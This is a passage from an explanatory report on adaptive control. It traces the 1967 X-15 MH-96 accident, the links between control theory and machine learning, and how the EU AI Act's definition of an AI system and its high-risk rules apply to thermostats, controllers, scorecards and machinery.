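| Model-reference adaptive | The result, for comparison with a specified response | The controller's parameters | Yes |
| Self-tuning | The result and the controller's own commands | The plant model and the controller's parameters | Yes |

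### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet. Its highest flight passed 350,000 feet, where the tail surfaces have almost no air to push against. Within minutes it was back in air dense enough for them to turn it sharply. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains of a conventional controller. From December 1961, the third flew with the Honeywell MH-96 controller, which set its own gain.

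The MH-96's designers wanted the highest gain that would keep the aircraft stable. The system raised the gain until the control loop just began to oscillate. A filter picked out oscillation near the frequency where the designers expected instability, and a circuit compared the oscillation's strength with a preset level. Motors turned the gain down if the oscillation was too strong and up if it was too weak. This method did not require measurements of airspeed or air density, or accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

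It worked well for years. The 1971 NASA report found the greatest improvement during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest, and only two persistent failures in 65 flights.

But the method depended on oscillation being a reliable sign of excessive gain. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, published by Thompson and Welsh in January 1970, describes two ways this sign could mislead the system. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contained frequencies that passed through the filter and could push the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so that the gain rose past the point of instability.

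Both errors occurred on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. Electrical noise from the arcs reached the MH-96 and repeatedly drove its gains down. In thin air the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters, which the MH-96 switched on and off automatically, using high gain as a sign of thin air. Because the gain was too low, the automatic thrusters stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

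The aircraft's nose drifted to the right. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a second-by-second account of what followed. Ground control kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. About three minutes after launch, he switched to manual thrusters. He had also switched his attitude display to a special mode for an experiment, and apparently misread it and steered further off course. By the time the X-15 had descended to 240,000 feet, it was pointing at right angles to its path, and it went into a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound.

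The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then the gains had risen to their maximum, because the large signals during the spin had hidden the oscillation that would normally have reduced them. As the X-15 fell into denser air, its tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, in a self-sustaining oscillation that engineers call a limit cycle. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

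Investigators have disagreed about how much each cause mattered. The accident board named vertigo as a contributing factor, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues call that speculation. They blame managers for not requiring tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the malfunctions. They attribute the break-up to the limit cycle, and add that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Disengaging the MH-96, as Adams was supposed to do when he took manual control, would probably have prevented the oscillation.

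Thompson and Welsh thought the adaptive concept was not solely responsible, but that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved". The system had worked as designed, but the designers had not considered that combination of conditions and pilot responses. Limit cycles also occurred without adaptive control, and Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported one with the X-15's ordinary stability system. The adaptive system added a way for stray signals to change the gain in flight.

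Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted off its heading, left its planned path, spun and developed a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not recover from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability proof accounts for the limits of the tail surfaces, and the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre despite the same fault.

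The simulation by Dydek and colleagues shows that a better adaptive controller can handle a severe fault that the MH-96 cannot. It does not support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. They assumed the disturbance could have caused the 80 per cent loss, whereas in NASA's account the noise acted mainly by lowering the gains. The simulation also did not include a pilot misreading a display. Dydek and colleagues are more careful in their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they ask how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

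By 1970, 48 years before the earliest of the legal definitions of AI discussed above, NASA engineers had described in print how a self-adjusting controller can respond to the wrong signal, and how one that passes years of flight tests can still fail in conditions its designers never considered. Thompson and Welsh also advised designers to check that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a simpler one before choosing it, since the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

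Engineers kept working on adaptive control after the X-15 Flight 3-65 crash. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only crash to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive part added. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded motion and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA (2015) reported that engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories before any launch.

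### Where control theory meets machine learning

The self-tuning controller's estimate of *b* is a small case of system identification, which means building a model of a plant from records of its inputs and outputs. With noisy readings, an engineer would use several at once. Let *z* stand for d*T*/d*t* + *aT*, which should equal *bu*, and suppose that heating levels of 2, 3 and 4 give values for *z* of 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The value of *b* that fits best, in the sense of leaving the smallest total squared error, is the sum of *u* × *z* divided by the sum of *u*²:

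*b* = (2.2 + 4.2 + 8.0) / (4 + 9 + 16) = 0.497

A data scientist would call this linear regression, which most machine learning courses teach near the start. If the engineer does the calculation once, before installing the controller, the result is a frozen model learned from data. The same arithmetic becomes adaptive control when the controller repeats it every hour and resets *K*.

The MIT rule changes a parameter in proportion to −*e*∇*e*, which is gradient descent on the squared error. Developers train neural networks with variants of the same procedure. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that pattern recognition researchers, like control engineers, were using such algorithms in the early 1960s. Bernard Widrow's Adaline filters, part of that work, helped lay the foundation for neural networks.

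Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error to earn a higher score, is even more closely related to control. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, revises a prediction of the future score whenever the next prediction disagrees with it. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the method's inventors first intended it for optimising neural networks, but researchers soon connected it to adaptive control. A 1992 article by Richard Sutton and colleagues was titled "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control". Feldbaum's conflict between probing and caution reappears in reinforcement learning as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

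Control engineers typically start from the physics of the system being controlled, leave a few numbers unknown and want a proof of stability, while machine learning developers typically start from a flexible model with many parameters and rely on tests with fresh data. But control researchers have been putting neural networks inside adaptive controllers since the 1990s, and these controllers keep adapting in use. Reinforcement learning developers often train a neural network controller in simulation and then freeze it, so it does not adapt in use.

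The heating controller has one learned parameter and a pedestrian detector may have millions, and engineers build systems with almost every number in between. Neither field has a threshold number of parameters that a legislator could adopt as a dividing line.

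## Which embedded systems does the EU definition include?

The definition in the EU's AI Act depends on whether a system "infers", and it sets no threshold number of parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines on what "infers" means, a pedestrian detector that does not learn after deployment is an AI system, but a simple thermostat is not. The guidelines give grounds for both including and excluding controllers that tune themselves or plan ahead.

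On 6 February 2025, four days after the EU definition of AI began to apply, the European Commission published a first version of its guidelines on the definition. It adopted the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and considers an exhaustive list of AI systems impossible.

### What counts as inference

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, 2026) points out that tax software runs on a machine, has an objective, produces outputs and can influence its surroundings. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines makes it optional. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel et al., 2025), written for a confederation of data protection officers,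 calls adaptiveness an indicator and concludes that a system trained once and then frozen is still covered.

The definition requires autonomy, but only a little. Under paragraph 18, a system is independent enough if it works out the output by itself, even when a person supplies the input. A thermostat easily meets this requirement.

The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission calls the "key, indispensable condition". In Recital 12 of the Act, inference means both the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mainly while a system is in use, and a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which developers mainly rely on while building the system. In paragraph 29, the Commission concludes that "infers how to generate outputs" in the Act refers to the building phase. A system's legal status therefore depends more on how its developers made it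 than on what it does afterwards. The pedestrian detector qualifies because its rule came from training data, even though it has not changed since.

The recital names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as two families of techniques that enable inference. In the second, people encode facts and rules, and a program reasons from them. The Commission's example is the early medical expert system, whose developers wrote down what doctors knew so that the program could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

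Including this second family makes the boundary hard to draw, because the same recital excludes systems based on rules that only people defined, and people also wrote the rules in expert systems. Expert systems presumably still count because they can chain hundreds of rules together to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down, while a thermostat just applies a single rule.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which predates the guidelines, puts traditional hand-written rule-based systems outside the Act, however complex or risky. One of its examples is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run. It also reports the opposing argument that the Act's purpose requires covering complex rule-based systems, because they can be as opaque as learned ones.

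*What's Really Different with AI?* makes a related criticism of Article 3(1), that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be said to infer. That is true of the article's wording alone, but recital 12 narrows the definition. The paper's own dividing line is whether human knowledge completely specifies a system, a criterion it takes from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

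### The four exclusions

In paragraph 41, the Commission says that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition, and it describes four groups of them.

**Basic data processing** means following fixed instructions that people wrote, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples are database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales charts, and a two-threshold thermostat also fits this category. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (2025), reach the same conclusion about a robotic leg component that registers ground contact when a signal passes a level that a person has set.

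**Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax method. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula people wrote, and chooses the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply.

**Simple prediction** covers systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, even if they technically use machine learning. One example is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. This exclusion probably covers a thermostat that sets its starting time by averaging how long the house took to warm up over the past week, even though it adapts in use. A definition based on adaptation in use would include this thermostat and exclude the pedestrian detector, which the guidelines count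 as AI.

**Aids to mathematical optimisation** speed up, improve or approximate well-established methods for finding the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, such as the heating schedule that burns the least fuel. Paragraphs 42 to 45 exclude these systems, including some that use machine learning. In one of the Commission's examples, a weather model uses learned approximations in place of slow calculations about clouds and turbulence. In another, a satellite network predicts demand and allocates power and bandwidth accordingly. The Commission reasons that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use is one sign of this.

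### Where the guidelines conflict

The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques in paragraph 39, but paragraph 48 excludes minimax, which is a search method. A lawyer could reconcile paragraph 39 with the optimisation exclusion by arguing that the exclusion covers only add-ons that make an optimiser faster. That argument doesn't resolve the conflict for chess programs, which search by themselves through possibilities that follow from encoded rules.

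The guidelines also contain smaller inconsistencies. Paragraph 39 includes sorting and matching among the operations by which an AI system can reason, but paragraph 46 includes sorting among the things an excluded database does. Early medical expert systems are a "prominent example" of AI in paragraph 39, but paragraph 55 refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining which ones. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) concluded from the February version that deciding whether a particular tool infers would be complex.

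How long a technique has been in use is also a poor guide to whether the definition covers it. The Commission counts early expert systems as AI, though they are decades old. It excludes the learned model in the satellite example, which may be quite new, partly because the model performs about as well as established methods. If age mattered, a product could drop out of the definition just because its technique had become familiar, even if the product and its dangers had not changed.

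In paragraph 41, the Commission explains that systems capable of narrow inference may still fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their ...". This is the most awkward phrase for embedded systems because it brings adaptation back into a definition that had made it optional.

Rossi and colleagues think "adjust autonomously" refers to self-learning. If so, no frozen model has this capacity after release, and the exclusion could cover most of the machine learning that the Commission plainly means to include. If the phrase means only that the output changes when the input does, then a thermostat has the capacity. It could also refer to learning during the building phase, which would at least fit paragraph 29, although the wording is an odd way to describe training. The Commission also doesn't define "limited", so manufacturers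 have very little guidance.

### Formulas with fitted numbers

The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in the optimisation exclusion. This is relevant to control engineering because engineers can use linear regression to estimate a plant's parameters. Logistic regression is similar but turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability.

Researchers interpret the passage differently. Rossi and colleagues regard regression as classical statistics and see no problem with excluding it. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up the fitting of regression models, not the models themselves. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, find the passage confusing. The Commission accepts that these models can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing, even though,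 under recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond such processing.

Two facts in Poretschkin and Naeven's paper favour including regression. An earlier draft of the Act from the EU's Council listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The final Act names credit scoring as a high-risk use, which lenders often do with logistic regression. Excluding the method would exempt much of an industry that legislators had singled out.

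Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much of each system's rule comes from data, to compare borderline cases. This report adds the control examples below to their scale.

| Level | What the data determine | Example from control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A thermostat with two thresholds chosen by an engineer |
| 1 | Numbers in a formula that people chose | A room model with a fitted heating coefficient |
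| 2 | Which of several prepared formulas to use | Automatic choice among several room models |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | A decision tree that sets a controller's gain |
| 4 | The structure and the features it works with | A neural network that detects pedestrians |

They conclude that the Act's definition excludes Level 0, includes Levels 3 and 4, and is unclear about Levels 1 and 2. Their scale does not cover logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so it can't be used to determine whether the definition includes a controller that reasons from a hand-written model.

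They then built two credit scorecards from the same public set of 150,000 borrower records, using 70 per cent of the records for training and the rest for testing. For one scorecard, an algorithm divided factors such as monthly income into brackets and chose which factors to keep. For the other, people made those choices after studying tables of default rates. Both scorecards used logistic regression to set the final weights.

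The two scorecards gave nearly the same results. On a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the automated scorecard reached 0.852 and the manual one 0.850. One recent payment 30 to 59 days late lowered a borrower's score by 13 points on the automated scorecard and 14 on the manual one. But the automated scorecard is an AI system because it is at Level 3, while the manual one is at Level 1 and may not be.

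A regulator with only the two finished scorecards could not reliably tell which was which. The same applies to an aircraft's gain schedule, which is at Level 0 if engineers fill in the table and at Level 3 if an algorithm derives the table's structure from flight data, even if every number is the same. A market inspector would need the development records, because testing the product would not reveal the difference. Poretschkin and Naeven add that a scorecard stays at Level 3 if an expert merges two similar brackets, but if the expert replaces all the data-derived brackets, that basis for calling it AI is gone.

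The experiment also exposes a problem with the simple-prediction exclusion, which, read literally, covers any system whose performance a basic method can achieve. If the manual scorecard counts as basic, its score of 0.850 supports excluding the automated one too. Rossi and colleagues object that the Commission does not explain whether "performance" means accuracy or behaviour, and sets no benchmark for either.

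Villalobos-Quesada takes a more legal approach, turning the seven elements into a questionnaire called the NAIS framework. For autonomy and inference, it has separate questions about development and use. Villalobos-Quesada tried it on SPIDeRR, a logistic regression model that uses a person's answers to an online form to estimate their probability of having a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the symptoms to include, a fitting procedure set the weights, and the weights will stay fixed during use.

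On the questionnaire, the system showed inference during development but little or none in use, when a person could in principle do the calculations by hand. It also showed some autonomy during development but none in use, because it starts only when a user asks it to. Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm classification. The guidelines seem more favourable to inclusion, since paragraph 10 allows an element to be present in only one phase, and under paragraph 18 a system that computes its own output from typed answers has enough autonomy. The remaining doubt is whether the model is a simple prediction system. The framework has been tested on only one system so far, and that test identified the points in dispute but did not establish whether two assessors would agree.

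### Classifying six machines

The table applies the guidelines to the four test systems and two kinds of controller that are harder to classify. It assumes engineers wrote the models in the stability control, the Kalman filter and the predictive controller, and that those models do not change in use.

| System | Adaptation in use | AI system under the EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | No | No |
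| Electronic stability control | No | Probably not |
| Self-tuning industrial controller | Yes | Unclear |
| Frozen pedestrian detector | No | Yes |
| Kalman filter | No | Probably not |
| Model predictive controller | No | Unclear |

The thermostat and the detector are easy cases. The definition excludes the thermostat because it carries out a rule that people wrote. It includes the detector because it is an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, which the Commission gives as an example of supervised learning.

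Electronic stability control seems to fall outside the definition because engineers wrote the controller's rule and the car only executes it. The controller is more complicated than a thermostat, but complexity is not the criterion. The best argument for inclusion is that Recital 12 describes inference as enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and stability control contains a model of how a car turns. But the recital describes what an AI system can do, and here the engineers did the modelling. If an algorithm had fitted the controller's constants to recordings of test drives, the controller would be at Level 1, where it is uncertain whether the definition applies.

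A Kalman filter is probably outside the definition, because the Commission places the decisive kind of inference in the building phase and the filter did not get its model or its updating rule from data. The argument for including it is that the Commission defines a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and a filter can estimate how fast a car is sliding sideways. The guidelines also accept the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and those premises can include a model and raw data. A filter that also estimates the car's own properties, such as its mass, raises the same question as the self-tuning controller.

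The Act and the guidelines lead to different conclusions about the self-tuning controller. The controller derives a model of the furnace from its own measurements, which fits recital 12's description of inference. It is also adaptive in the Commission's sense.

But the guidelines contain an exclusion that closely fits the furnace controller. Paragraph 43 covers physics-based systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters "that are then fed into the established physics models". Under paragraph 45, automatic self-adjustments may not count if they improve a system's computational performance rather than adjust its decision-making model "in an intelligent way". The controller's adjustments change its decisions, not its computing speed, so this reason for exclusion does not really apply. The guidelines don't help to determine whether recalculating a gain is "intelligent". A regulator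 who followed them would probably leave the controller out, while a court that started from recital 12 could easily include it.

The model predictive controller has the strongest claim to be AI among the machines that do not learn. It has an explicit objective (a scoring formula), encoded knowledge (a model) and a method for searching through possible plans. Paragraph 39 covers all three almost word for word. But the excluded chess program also looks ahead, scores the possibilities with a formula that people wrote, makes one move and then starts again. It is hard to see why that program should be a classical heuristic if a controller that plans the next few hours of heating is AI.

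Adding machine learning can make the controller harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to imitate the optimiser so that the controller responds faster. The network is at Level 4 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, which should make it AI. But it is a learned approximation of an established optimisation method, so paragraph 42 appears to exclude it. Inclusion would be much more likely if the developer instead used a neural network to learn the model of the plant from data, and the optimiser relied on that model for its decisions.

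### Systems that combine techniques

Many products contain several of these parts. Rossi and colleagues studied robotic knees and ankles whose motors do some of the work of the missing muscles. The lowest layer of the control system is a PID controller that adjusts the motor current. Above it, a model trained on data from healthy people calculates how much torque the joint needs. The top layer identifies the wearer's activity, such as walking on level ground or climbing stairs. A human operator currently does this, but the engineers plan to automate it.

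Lawyers in the team first formed views about how the definition applied, and bioengineers confirmed or corrected them in about ten hours of workshops in March and April 2025. The workshops produced a thesaurus comparing how lawyers and engineers use the same words. The bioengineers rejected the Commission's view that adaptiveness means self-learning. They call a prosthetic leg adaptive if it switches to a stored set of parameters when its wearer reaches a staircase, even though it has learned nothing. They also thought that most, and possibly all, control algorithms infer in some sense. The exclusions rely on words such as "simple", "basic" and "traditional", which had no standard technical meaning for the bioengineers.

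The team did not decide whether the leg is an AI system. The trained middle layer is a strong reason to think it is, especially under Poretschkin and Naeven's rule that the highest-level component determines the level of the whole. Under that rule, a PID controller that would fall outside the definition on its own becomes part of an AI system once a trained model supplies its target. The pedestrian detector would have the same effect on the hand-written braking module connected to it. The thesaurus comes from one team working on one kind of device, so it is better evidence that the terms are ambiguous than of how engineers in general use them.

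### Who decides

Someone at the company that makes a product will usually be the first person to apply the definition to it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's classification rules, and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. Eleven used it under observation, each with a real project, and the other 67 used it alone. One of the observed projects estimated voltages in an electricity grid from measurements at substations, and another ran a building's heating and ventilation.

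In the observed sessions, users often struggled to decide whether their system was an AI system. Only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, but nine of those 21 named a question about other EU product laws, so the figure doesn't measure trouble with the AI definition. Schnitzer and colleagues saw some users misclassify their systems but gave no error rate. They also finished collecting data before February 2025, so their study can't show whether the Commission's guidelines have helped.

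Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, usually when a national court refers a question to it. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria referred 17 questions in November 2024 in a dispute over unpaid telephone bills, after a customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under the AI Act. The Court of Justice can also reject a reference without ruling on its substance. In its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2025), it found another reference from the Sofia court manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

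Another Bulgarian case, a dispute between two insurers, is closer to control engineering. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), an expert witness prepared a report using software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. If the software applies human-written equations of motion, a ruling on whether it infers would also help classify Kalman filters and predictive controllers.

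The Court of Justice may not need to decide whether the software is AI, because the Sofia court asked whether it is a *high-risk* AI system and the Court could simply answer no. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, argues for that answer on a literal reading of the Act's high-risk list, since the relevant entry concerns systems for judicial authorities and an expert witness is not a judicial authority.

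Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, advises organisations to "err on the side of caution" when they are unsure whether the definition covers a system. Villalobos-Quesada, who reports this advice, has already seen overly cautious readings in practice and warns that they could create unnecessary compliance work for simple statistical systems.

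## Which AI safety devices do the EU's high-risk rules reach?

A device that counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act carries few duties unless it is also high-risk. Under Article 6(1), AI in products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale. Neither condition depends on whether the system senses, learns or adapts.

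Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records, provide for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. These duties will come directly from the AI Act for lifts and medical devices, and through each sector's own law for cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. As of December 2026, none of these duties applies to any of these products yet.

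### What makes something a safety component

The current definition of a safety component comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Both routes were in the original Act, but it did not define "safety function". Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The provider decides the intended purpose and states it in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a manufacturer has considerable control over whether a component qualifies under the first route. It has much less control over the second,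 which depends on what happens when the component goes wrong.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer can't exempt an automatic brake by marketing it as a convenience. Paragraph 1c concerns third-party assessment.

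The EU's legislators explain in recital 7 that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. But paragraph 1a probably removes very few systems from that category, because a system that has no safety purpose and cannot fail dangerously did not meet the old definition either. The amendment mostly helps manufacturers who were unsure, by clarifying that operating inside a regulated product does not by itself give software a safety function.

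### Robots, lifts and thermostats

Most of the available examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The draft quotes the older definition of a safety component because the Omnibus was not yet law. But it explains "safety function" in almost the same words that legislators adopted two months later, so most of its examples should still apply.

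The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. No final version appears to have been published as of early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

One of the European Commission's examples is a camera system that detects people in a robot's work area and stops or slows the robot. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles may have a different purpose, such as moving passengers efficiently, but it qualifies because a malfunction could injure someone. Lane assistance also qualifies, even if the manufacturer intends it only to make driving more pleasant, because a malfunction could steer the car into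 a collision.

The Commission reads "endangers" as putting someone at risk, so a failure can qualify even if it is unlikely to injure anyone. But the failure must be more than a theoretical possibility. Failures include wrong outputs as well as breakdowns, so a camera system malfunctions if it classifies a crouching worker as a crate, even if its electronics work perfectly.

An AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. The same software could therefore qualify in one boiler but not in another that is designed to prevent those outcomes. An AI system that only plans when the heating comes on does not qualify if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

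The Commission puts a smart thermostat that learns a household's routines in the same harmless group. The strictest sensing-and-adaptation test would include this thermostat and exclude the robot's camera system if its model is frozen. Article 6(1) covers the camera system but not the thermostat, because its test depends on what each device is for and what happens when it fails.

### When a product needs an independent check

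EU product laws use a common set of assessment procedures, called modules. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most other modules involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks.

Some laws let manufacturers of certain products use module A, and so avoid a third-party check, but only if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. It is not obvious that these products "require" a third-party check, but the European Commission argues that they do, because the law still singles them out for closer scrutiny. On this reading, a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect whether its AI system is high-risk. A recital in the EU's new toy safety law states the same position.

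Under Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a toy or lift can still use the self-assessment option where the product law offers one, but only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard had since appeared. That standard covers quality management, which is outside Section 2. Unless standards covering those requirements follow by 2028, or the Commission issues common specifications instead, manufacturers will not be able to use the self-assessment option.

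Paragraph 1c narrows the second condition by excluding third-party checks that the law requires solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This could matter for a wireless thermostat, because the EU's Radio Equipment Directive lets the manufacturer assess the device's safety without a notified body or harmonised standards. If the thermostat could fail dangerously, it would be a safety component, but a check on its use of the radio spectrum would not make it high-risk.

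The second condition therefore relies on judgements that legislators made when they wrote each product law, often before AI was common in the product. If manufacturers may assess a type of product themselves, AI added to it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it creates a new danger.

### Where the duties come from

Annex I has two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products, but the manufacturer addresses them in the assessment that the product law already requires.

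Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, high-risk AI in these products is subject to Article 6(1), which classifies it, and Article 60a, which allows testing in real conditions. Articles 102 to 112 also apply, and mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The Act's AI requirements bind a manufacturer only once lawmakers add them to the sector's law, and the rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes, apply on the same condition. Lane assistance can therefore be high-risk under the Act even though its manufacturer has none of the usual duties under it.

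The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The entries in this table apply if each device is an AI system and its product needs a third-party check.

| Device | Safety component | Source of the AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot | Yes, by purpose | Machinery law, after further legislation |
| Lift door control | Yes, if failure could injure someone | AI Act |
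| Lane assistance | Yes, if failure could cause a collision | Vehicle law, after further legislation |
| Gas combustion control | Yes, if failure could cause poisoning, fire or explosion | AI Act |
| Comfort thermostat | No | None |

The Omnibus also postponed the duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). The EU's legislators blamed the delay on missing standards and on member states that had not yet set up the authorities to run the system.

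A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A lift door controller that goes on sale in July 2028 could in principle remain outside the new requirements for years.

### What applies to machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its general safety requirements will apply to machines with or without AI. Software can be a safety component under the regulation, but the definition is narrower than the AI Act's. The component must have a safety function and be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it. A camera system that a robot manufacturer builds in and never sells separately doesn't qualify. It can still be a safety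 component under the AI Act, whose definition applies to Article 6(1).

The specific requirements for high-risk AI in machinery do not exist yet. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators empower the Commission to adopt. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to an act, and can extend that period by two more.

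Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with those standards will be presumed to meet the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. This is of little practical use for now because most of the standards are unfinished and the regulation does not yet contain those requirements.

If the AI in a machine is not high-risk, the rest of the AI Act still applies to it, because Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk systems. Software that forecasts crop yields from a farm robot's measurements, for example, would normally not be high-risk.

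### Self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation also contains the closest thing in EU law to an adaptation test. Part A of its Annex I requires third-party assessment for six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, the fifth category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The sixth is machinery with such systems built in.

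This rule determines who checks a product and has no bearing on whether the product counts as AI. The manufacturer of a product in Part A must use a notified body even if it has followed every relevant standard. Manufacturers of products in Part B can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The criteria for Part A include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies, both of which apply to machine learning.

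Annex III of the regulation contains a second requirement, in a passage quoted by IBF Solutions, a company that sells machinery compliance software. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment any hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from the "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour.

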